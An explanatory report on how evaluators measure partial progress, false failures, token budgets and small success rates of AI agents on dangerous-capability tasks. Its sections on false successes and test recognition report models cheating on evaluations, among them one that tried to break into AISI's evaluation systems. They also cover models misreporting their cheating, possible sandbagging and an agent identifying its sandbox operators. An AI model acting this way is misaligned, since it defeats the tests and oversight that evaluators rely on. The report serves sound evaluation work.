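# Measuring how close an AI agent is to completing a task it fails, and what this says about dangerous capabilities

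## What it means for an agent to be close to a task it fails

Evaluators give AI agents tasks such as repairing a piece of software, reproducing a published experiment or breaking into a simulated computer network. Many record only whether the agent finished. Developers and governments rely on some of these tests to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, or will have it soon. Judging whether it will have the capability soon depends a good deal on how the agent failed, which a pass/fail score does not show.

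Suppose a task has ten steps in a fixed order. One agent never gets past step one, while another completes eight steps every time and gets stuck at step nine. Pass/fail scoring gives both agents zero. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that such scoring obscures real differences among failing agents. Their example is almost the same, with one agent that completes eight of ten subtasks and another that completes only one.

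Agents often complete part of a task they fail. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks and awarded credit for each part completed. Of the 782 attempts, 50 earned at least 95% of the credit, which counted as a pass, and 241 earned less than 5%. The other 491 fell in between, and a pass/fail score would not distinguish them from the 241. Two of the models, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, passed no tasks, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 25% of the credit and came close to passing five times, while Grok 4.20 averaged 10%.

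The same thing happens in tests of dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A pass/fail score would have stayed at zero until Mythos Preview, then jumped to 30%. Such scores give late warning because they don't change until a model already has the capability. The step count rose earlier, although nobody could have used it to predict when a model would first finish.

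### The basic terms

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands, reading files or sending messages. Evaluators call this software the scaffold. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the scaffold as repeatedly prompting the model and letting it interact with its environment. In practice, the scaffold also runs the tool calls the model writes and manages the model's memory. Changing the scaffold can change the result even when the model stays the same.

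A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first prompt to the end, and the transcript is the record of that run. Runs by the same agent can differ because a language model's output involves chance. The end-to-end success rate is the probability that one unaided run completes the whole task.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use on a task before the evaluator stops the run. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens for short, self-contained hacking tasks. It keeps this limit low so that it can compare models over time. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents attempt multi-step attacks, and thinks agents would probably do better still with more.

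A time horizon measures a model's capability by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. For instance, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if it has a budget of 2.5 million tokens and the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. A time horizon summarises performance over many tasks and is a poor guide to any single one, because agents struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

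A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or government judges that stronger safeguards are needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) places it where access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. No test measures this directly. Evaluators can't, for example, let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use safer tasks as stand-ins.

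### Five meanings of "close"

People who call an agent close to completing a task may mean that it has a small chance of succeeding now, that it already does a large part of the work, that it needs little help, that it would succeed with more compute or better elicitation, or that a model released soon will succeed. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

An agent can be close to a task in the sense that it has a small but non-zero chance of completing it now, as measured by its end-to-end success rate. A single run can miss this chance. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier code, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better per run, at 17.8%, but worse over four attempts, at 24.6% of the tasks.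 Which of the two is closer to the tasks it usually fails therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

The share of the work done is a different quantity. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved 18.5% of its runs. A high share can also be less impressive than it sounds. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research work, agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 met about 65% of the detailed criteria on the tasks they failed, and agents built on the weaker Kimi K2.6 still met about 52%. Meeting about half the criteria therefore seems to be typical of a clear failure on those tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer applications, found a similar pattern. Larger token budgets mostly added partial progress that every strong agent reached with relatively few tokens, and Claude Opus led GPT-5.5 because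 it finished more of what it had started. No model in the comparison finished any task longer than 163 minutes.

An agent may also be close in the sense that a little help would let it complete the task. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent directs two workers in Cairo over chat to try to assemble as many USB desk lamps as possible. Unaided, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial and Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2, both far short of the nine that the researchers' own plan yields. When Ahmed and Khalil added a one-page hint on where to buy parts and who could wire them, GPT-6.1 Sol rose to 9.2 lamps and Claude Opus 5.5 only to 4.6, a reversal that could not have been predicted from the unaided scores. GPT-6.1 Sol had apparently been missing little more than local knowledge. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ahmed and Khalil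 wrote the hint around GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes. They also ran that model only once on each of five versions of the task.

An agent can also be close to a task in the sense that it would succeed under better conditions. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, compute or further training. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. More compute alone can also help, but the gain varies by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million on a set of hard mathematics problems increased the success rate of six models by about 12 percentage points on average. On a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million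 added only 0.3 points. Some failures therefore happen because the agent runs out of tokens, while others persist at every budget tried so far.

In a 2026 review of metrics, METR, a research non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, describes two ways to report an agent's performance. An evaluator can fix the resources an agent may use and report its score, as most do, or fix the score and report the resources the agent needs to reach it. The second figure is closer to a measure of distance from success. For example, an agent that needs 3 million tokens to reach the score narrowly fails under a limit of 2.5 million. But if the agent never reaches the score, there is no finite figure to report.

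An agent can be close to a task in the sense that a model released soon will complete it. This is a forecast about a successor, and it can be true of an agent that looks far from success by every other measure. AISI's results show how soon this can happen. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network attack in 6 of 10.

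### Close in one sense and far in another

The numbers below are calculated from assumptions about two agents. The first, described earlier, completes eight steps in every run and gets stuck at step nine because it lacks a skill that step requires, though it could complete step ten. The second is erratic, with a 70% chance of completing any given step, and stops at its first failure.

| Sense of "close" | Agent stuck at step nine | Erratic agent |
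|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in one run | 0 | 2.8% (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times) |
| Steps completed, on average | 8 of 10 | 2.3 of 10 |
| Help it needs to finish | One step, always the same | Three steps on average, never the same ones |
| Compute for 100 more runs | No success | 94% chance of at least one success |
| A better model | Succeeds once it has the missing skill | Succeeds in 35% of runs if each step becomes 90% reliable |

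A partial-progress score, the share of steps a run completed, would rank the stuck agent far ahead. But the erratic agent is the better choice for someone who needs the task done only once and is willing to pay for a hundred runs, while the stuck agent is better for someone with an expert at hand who can do step nine. Real agents mix the two patterns, and an average step count cannot separate them.

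### Why the distinction matters for dangerous capabilities

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, but an evaluator who runs the erratic agent ten times has about a 75% chance of seeing only failures, and may well report that the agent cannot do the task. As Højmark and colleagues note, the expected number of runs until the first success is one divided by the success rate, which is about 35 here. METR's review uses a formula from earlier work by Erol and colleagues to calculate the expected cost of a success, dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. At 20 dollars a run, the erratic agent's first success would cost about 700 dollars on average, which is not much of an obstacle.

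This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker can tell when one has worked, and that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the money spent on the run. The last assumption is doubtful for some attacks, because a failed intrusion into a defended network may alert the defenders. AISI points out that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A rare success matters more where an attacker can practise in private, for instance on a copy of the target's software.

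Safeguards also take time to build, so Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare them based on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. Evaluations happen only at intervals. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their capabilities have grown materially. If a model fails one test, its successor may become able to pass before the next test. Developers therefore try to leave a safety buffer, a margin of months or of training compute between the test result that makes them act and the threshold, and Google sets alert thresholds for this purpose. A pass/fail test of the full task doesn't help with this, because its score stays at zero while the developer could be preparing. Shah and colleagues prefer evaluations that capture gradual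 improvement, for example through milestones, the intermediate states of a task that an evaluator can check.

The five meanings also differ in who could use the capability and what response makes sense. If an agent already succeeds in 3% of runs, the capability is available now to anyone patient enough to keep trying, and safeguards introduced with the next model come too late. An agent that needs one expert hint is mainly useful to someone who has access to the expert. On compute, McFadyen and colleagues observe that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets indicate what everyone else could. It is harder to know how to respond when an agent completes a large share of the steps but still fails. This may be the first sign of a coming success, as Li and colleagues expect of near-misses, or it may be the easy partial progress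 seen in *OSWorld 2.0*. Adding safeguards after every such result would cost money and restrict legitimate uses.

### The order of measurement

To find out how close a failing agent is to completing a task, an evaluator should first check that the agent failed because it lacks a skill, since a broken tool or a tight token budget can also produce a score of zero. Repeated runs then give an estimate of the agent's chance of success, or at least an upper limit on it. If every run fails, the evaluator can count the steps the agent completed in each one. Starting the agent at successive stages of the task gives more information, because the evaluator can multiply the success rates of the stages to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. Measuring how much help the agent needs shows what it lacks.

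All of these measurements describe the agent that was tested. Applying them to a later model requires a forecast, which is difficult because small gains in the reliability of each step can suddenly make an agent able to complete a long task. The judgement about a capability threshold comes last and has to be based on both the measurements and the forecast.

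## Checking that the failure is not caused by the test

A failed run is evidence that an agent lacks a capability only if the test gave it a fair chance. Often the test didn't, for example because a server crashed, the model refused to start, or the agent ran out of tokens halfway through useful work. These are false failures. A false success is a run in which an agent gets credit without doing the task as intended. False successes matter here too, partly because evaluators often correct them by recording more failures.

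### Sorting failures by cause

Evaluators find false failures mainly by reading transcripts, a practice that goes back at least to guidelines METR published in March 2024. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to the model's underlying capability, a bug fix or a little extra training removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Some failures fall in between, and METR calls these tradeoffs. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt its performance on others.

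The table groups METR's examples, and some from AISI, by what an evaluator would see in the transcript.

| Cause | What the transcript shows | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | A missing file, a crashed server, or correct work that the scorer marks wrong | Repairs the task and reruns it |
| Tool or format error | Cut-off instructions, tools that don't work, answers in the wrong format | Repairs the scaffold and reruns the task |
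| Refusal | The model declines, or stops working and gives the user advice | Changes the prompt or trains the refusal away, then reruns |
| Exhausted budget | The run stops while the agent is still making progress | Raises the budget and reruns |
| Real inability | Wrong reasoning or forgotten information, with working tools and tokens to spare | Tries to improve the agent on practice tasks, then lets the failure stand |

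METR's procedure requires two sets of tasks. On the development set, evaluators may tune the model, the prompts and the scaffold until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. They then run the agent on a separate test set to get the reported score. If they find a false failure on the test set, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. An outsider can check their work by reading the transcripts of failed runs and confirming that each failure has an explanation.

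Corrections of this kind are supposed to move the score only upwards. METR treats a score that falls after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as a sign that someone is gaming the test. This rule makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous capability, but it biases the result. METR acknowledges the bias in its later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and removed seven problematic tasks. The model's 50% time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The horizon of the older GPT-5 rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the broken tasks had made both models look less capable without distorting the comparison between them. The change was small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ranged from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

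Some faults can be spotted from the scores alone, without reading transcripts. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be facing ambiguous instructions or a tool that sometimes crashes. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. METR also advises running the whole procedure on a well-known model to see whether the result is plausible. METR described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" when it published them, and had not tested whether its categories behave as expected.

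### What transcripts reveal at scale

There are soon too many transcripts to read in full. In an early case study, AISI had 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. In these tasks, an agent has to find a hidden string, the flag, by breaking into a system or reverse-engineering a program. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. AISI's researchers read a sample of the failures by hand, noted what looked odd, and then searched the full set for it automatically.

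One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually sent them through the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer recorded all these attempts as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

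Other models gave up after a first attempt and wrote messages that called the task impossible, requested more information or gave the user next steps. Such messages made up 20% to 60% of three models' output on ten tasks that no model had solved. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". The success rates did not show any of these behaviours.

The models in the study came out between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI's scan for refusals and resignation found almost none in the newest model from each of the two developers. This is only partly reassuring, because the scan covered a small selection of tasks and a keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of the transcripts from one of these two models.

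AISI also could not tell which of the failures would have disappeared with a different prompt or scaffold. A transcript can suggest that a failure is false, but the evaluator has to fix the suspected cause and rerun the task to find out. If the agent then succeeds, the first failure was false, but if it fails again, the failure may be real or another fault may have caused it. AISI has since released two open-source tools for this kind of work, Inspect Scout and Transect.

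### False successes

A success can be false even when the model doesn't cheat. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. An evaluator who relied on the tests would have greatly overestimated how close the agent was to doing a programmer's job.

Other false successes come from shortcuts. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its old transcripts and found models that had looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. Some had crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting a particular weakness, as the task required.

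AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often models attempt this. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. A second language model read the transcripts and flagged such actions. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from AISI's charts, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

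These figures count attempts and are minimums, because the monitoring model may have missed some. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Asking the models whether they cheated is not a good substitute for this review. They did not reliably report their cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

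A broken environment can also lead a model to cheat. The most persistent attempt AISI describes happened on a task that its staff had misconfigured, so it had no legitimate solution. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Neither failing nor passing such a task shows whether a model has the ability the task was meant to measure.

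Once evaluators have found cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) found no satisfactory way to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
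|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

Each treatment rests on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody has observed and which may well be wrong for some runs. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors on software and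 research tasks.

The same choice had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, moving the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the run, since only an attempt without cheating shows whether the model can do the task. Rewording the instructions may also help, because METR believes prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

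### Models that recognise the test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, and could in principle fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about its evaluation environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite measures to prevent this. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it, and could just as well try harder.

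If a model deliberately holds back, the evaluator can't tell from its failures how much more it could have done. Repeating the test doesn't help, because every run underestimates the model's ability. The available checks are indirect. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared the result with other benchmarks and with the trend, and read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also told METR that nobody had suppressed the relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR found no sign of sandbagging, but it called its evidence weak and had not independently verified OpenAI's statements.

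Evaluators can also test the elicitation procedure itself. In its 2024 guidelines, METR suggests trying it on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the procedure can't bring out an ability the evaluators know is there, they should not treat a less familiar model's failure as strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

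### Success as a curve over the token budget

The most common doubtful failure is probably a run that stops at its token limit. To find out whether more tokens would have helped, an evaluator can set a high limit and record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues construct their curves this way, showing the share of runs that had succeeded within t tokens for any budget t.

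Suppose an agent makes five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each, and three succeed, after 1 million, 8 million and 30 million tokens. These five runs give a success rate of 20% at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. An evaluator who had set the limit at 2.5 million would have counted four runs as failures, though two of them only needed more tokens. If the success rate is still rising at the highest budget, 60% is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

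These curves have some weaknesses. METR notes that an agent which knows its budget may plan around it, so the first 2.5 million tokens of a long run are not the same as a run limited to 2.5 million. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is. The curves by McFadyen and colleagues also give credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. In half of the runs on their five main benchmarks, they told the model whether each answer was right. A hacker can usually get this feedback by seeing whether an exploit works, but someone working on an open research question usually can't get it.

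AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) provides the strongest evidence that ordinary budgets are too small. AISI ran the tests alongside Irregular, which has its own private hacking evaluations. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI illustrates the trend with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling.

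AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published a few months later, measures the effect in time horizons. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' 80% time horizon on narrow hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the trend over the past year look about 60% steeper. By this measure, the budget AISI had been using to compare models was too small to show most of what the best ones could do on these tasks.

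### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI looked for the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared this with the time a skilled human needs. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

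A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. Under a fixed cap, an agent has enough tokens for a full attempt at short tasks but gets cut off partway through long ones. No model completed AISI's 20-hour corporate network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. So a cap that is too low produces false failures mainly on long tasks, and results on those tasks determine how high the measured time horizon is.

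Individual tasks scatter widely around the formula's trend, and AISI has checked the formula only for hacking and software tasks. AISI also estimates that a task needs roughly thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These amounts grow faster than the formula predicts. With an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, a 40-hour week of work should need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour of work, but AISI's estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand. AISI describes the underlying analysis as forthcoming, and until it appears, neither the formula nor the rough amounts are a safe basis for setting the token budget of a very long task.

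The formula does suggest that the token budget was not the only thing limiting the agents. If it had been, a budget 20 times larger should have made the time horizon at least 20 times longer, but the horizon became about seven times longer. So many of the failures that remained at 50 million tokens were probably due to a lack of ability, or to some other cause besides the budget.

Single runs at these budgets are fairly cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. Repeating long runs over many tasks is expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once its estimate of the success rate is precise enough, and requires more data when the rate appears to be below 1%. The savings could pay for longer runs, although AISI's reported tests used question-answering and writing benchmarks, where runs are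 short.

Irregular has proposed using the cost per success to choose a budget. This cost is high at very low budgets, because hardly any run succeeds, and at very high budgets, because much of the money goes to runs that went wrong long before they ended. It is lowest somewhere in between, and AISI suggests setting the budget there to capture most of a model's capability without overspending.

The token budget with the lowest cost per success can be much too small for judging whether a failure is real. In AISI's illustration, if success rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget and every run uses its whole budget, the cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the agent succeeds roughly 8% of the time. At 50 million tokens it succeeds 30% of the time. An evaluator who stopped at 3 million would miss most of those successes, and an attacker who badly wanted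 one particular task done would pay for more tokens.

### Where extra tokens help little

The results of McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, seem at first to contradict this. They found that exceeding the budgets typical of published evaluations improved results very little on two software benchmarks and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, whereas AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks.

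Most of the disagreement comes from the different starting budgets. AISI measured the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the upper end of typical published budgets, which was 7.3 million tokens for one software benchmark and 16 million for the other. Much of the gain that AISI reports occurs below those budgets. The budget increases they measured also differ greatly in size, so the last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

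| Benchmark | Typical budget and largest tested | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
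| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On this scale, TerminalBench is in the same group as the mathematics problems. Its gain was small because the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, however, are close to flat.

Both AISI and McFadyen and colleagues think extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. An agent that runs its code or tries an exploit can see when something is wrong and use its remaining tokens to fix it. A model answering a medical question without tools has little to check its answer against. This is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain the result on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can also run code. McFadyen and colleagues add that the HealthBench result may partly reflect their scaffold or the language model that graded the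 answers.

Also, a flat curve shows only that longer runs don't help. In McFadyen and colleagues' HealthBench tests, a single long run had a 50% chance of producing a good answer. Splitting the same number of tokens across ten separate runs raised the chance of getting at least one good answer to 78%, though someone would still have to pick it out.

How large a budget is sufficient therefore depends on both the kind of task and the model. METR once used a limit of 2 million tokens because this seemed high enough not to hold agents back, but Sato conceded in a forum comment that the choice was possibly outdated. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. On AISI's hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at 50 million. Newer models generally gain more from large budgets than older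 ones, so a budget that was sufficient for one model may be too small for its successor.

### When to call a failure a failure

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it wants to find by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget grows. It has not yet published figures. McFadyen and colleagues offer a test that an evaluator can use now on a whole set of tasks. It compares the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half the budget:

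growth = (success at full budget − success at half budget) ÷ 0.301

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 point weak. If an agent solves 40% of the tasks at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, growth is about 10 points, and the budget is too small. If it goes from 40% to 40.2%, growth is about 0.7 points, and most of the remaining failures are probably not due to the budget.

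This test is useless for a single task that the agent has never completed. The success rate is zero at every budget, so the curve is perfectly flat however close the agent may be. AISI's corporate network attack would have passed the test at 20 million tokens. For such a task the evaluator needs other evidence, and can reasonably treat the budget as large enough when four conditions hold:

- The budget is several times what agents have needed for solved tasks of similar human length.
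- The agent reached no further milestones in the second half of the budget.
- The failed runs ended for some reason other than the token limit.
- Several fresh runs with the same budget also failed.

Benchmarks differ on the third condition. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the model ran out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other failed runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. This is partly because the researchers stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row, but a model that repeats itself is unlikely to need more tokens.

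Fresh runs matter because an agent can use up a large token budget on a bad start. An agent that runs for millions of tokens has to condense its history periodically to make room for new work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that, after the first few condensations, a long run improves no faster than repeated fresh attempts would. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones, with each arrangement using 100 million tokens in total.

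For tasks that take people weeks, an evaluator may run out of money before meeting all four conditions. An honest report would then give the token limit alongside the score of zero, for example "not solved at 50 million tokens".

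## Estimating a small chance of success from repeated attempts

Once an evaluator has ruled out faults in the test, the most direct way to find out whether a failing agent has a small chance of success is to run it many more times. Often every run fails. This doesn't prove that the agent can't do the task, but it limits how high its success rate can be.

### What zero successes show

Suppose an agent has an end-to-end success rate p and makes n independent runs. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long row of failures would be a strange coincidence. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which the coincidence would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

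95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 failed runs the bound is about 26%, after 100 it is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

These bounds are loose. If an agent completes a task once in 400 runs on average, 100 runs will produce no success about 78% of the time (0.9975¹⁰⁰). An evaluator would need about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

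In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made eight runs at each of 128 tasks and never solved 83 of them. In another eight runs per task, modified versions of the agent solved seven of the 83 at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because the original agent might also have solved some of these tasks with more runs. A task with a true success rate of 10% stays unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time.

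Eight failures put the upper bound on the success rate for each of those tasks at 31%, but only 1.5% of the later runs succeeded. We can't tell from the later runs whether all 83 tasks were very hard or most were impossible. If each task had a 1.5% success rate, we would expect about nine to have produced a success, which is close to the seven that did. A rate of 6% on twenty tasks and zero on the other 63 would fit about as well.

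The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that each one gave the agent a fair chance. Ten runs that all fail because of the same broken tool provide no more evidence than one.

### The chance of at least one success in k attempts

Evaluators call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. For a single task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The agent that succeeds once in 400 runs has a pass@100 of 22% and a pass@1,000 of 92%.

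In practice nobody knows p. Putting the measured share of successes into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it lowers the result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirm this bias by simulation and use an unbiased estimator from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. If c of n runs succeeded,

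estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, suppose 2 of 10 runs succeeded and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the measured 20% into the first formula would have given 67%.

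The estimator requires k to be no larger than n, so it can't estimate pass@100 from ten runs. A single lucky success in ten runs is enough to give an estimated pass@10 of 100%. If every run fails, the estimate is zero for every k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the estimated standard error is also zero. A results table could therefore show 0% with no uncertainty after ten failures, although the true success rate might be as high as 26%.

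An agent can have a high pass@k and still be very unreliable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, pairs pass@k with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent with a 20% success rate has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.03% chance of succeeding in all five. A company that wants to automate routine work needs a high pass^k, while pass@k matters more for an attacker who can retry.

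With agents, pass@k also depends on how long each attempt may last. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance of at least one success in k runs that each allow at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. Raising T, like raising a token budget, can produce successes that no number of shorter runs would. The paper treats the value at large k as a sign of whether the agent can ever produce a correct answer. This is reasonable in theory, but a real evaluation has a finite k, and even 1,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.3%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, pass@k also neither predicts nor bounds what a model could achieve after further training.

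### What one success costs

The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At the roughly $10 that AISI paid for a long run, an agent that succeeds once in 400 runs costs $4,000 per success on average. The actual cost varies widely. Half the time the first success comes within about 280 runs ($2,800), but one time in twenty it takes more than about 1,200 ($12,000).

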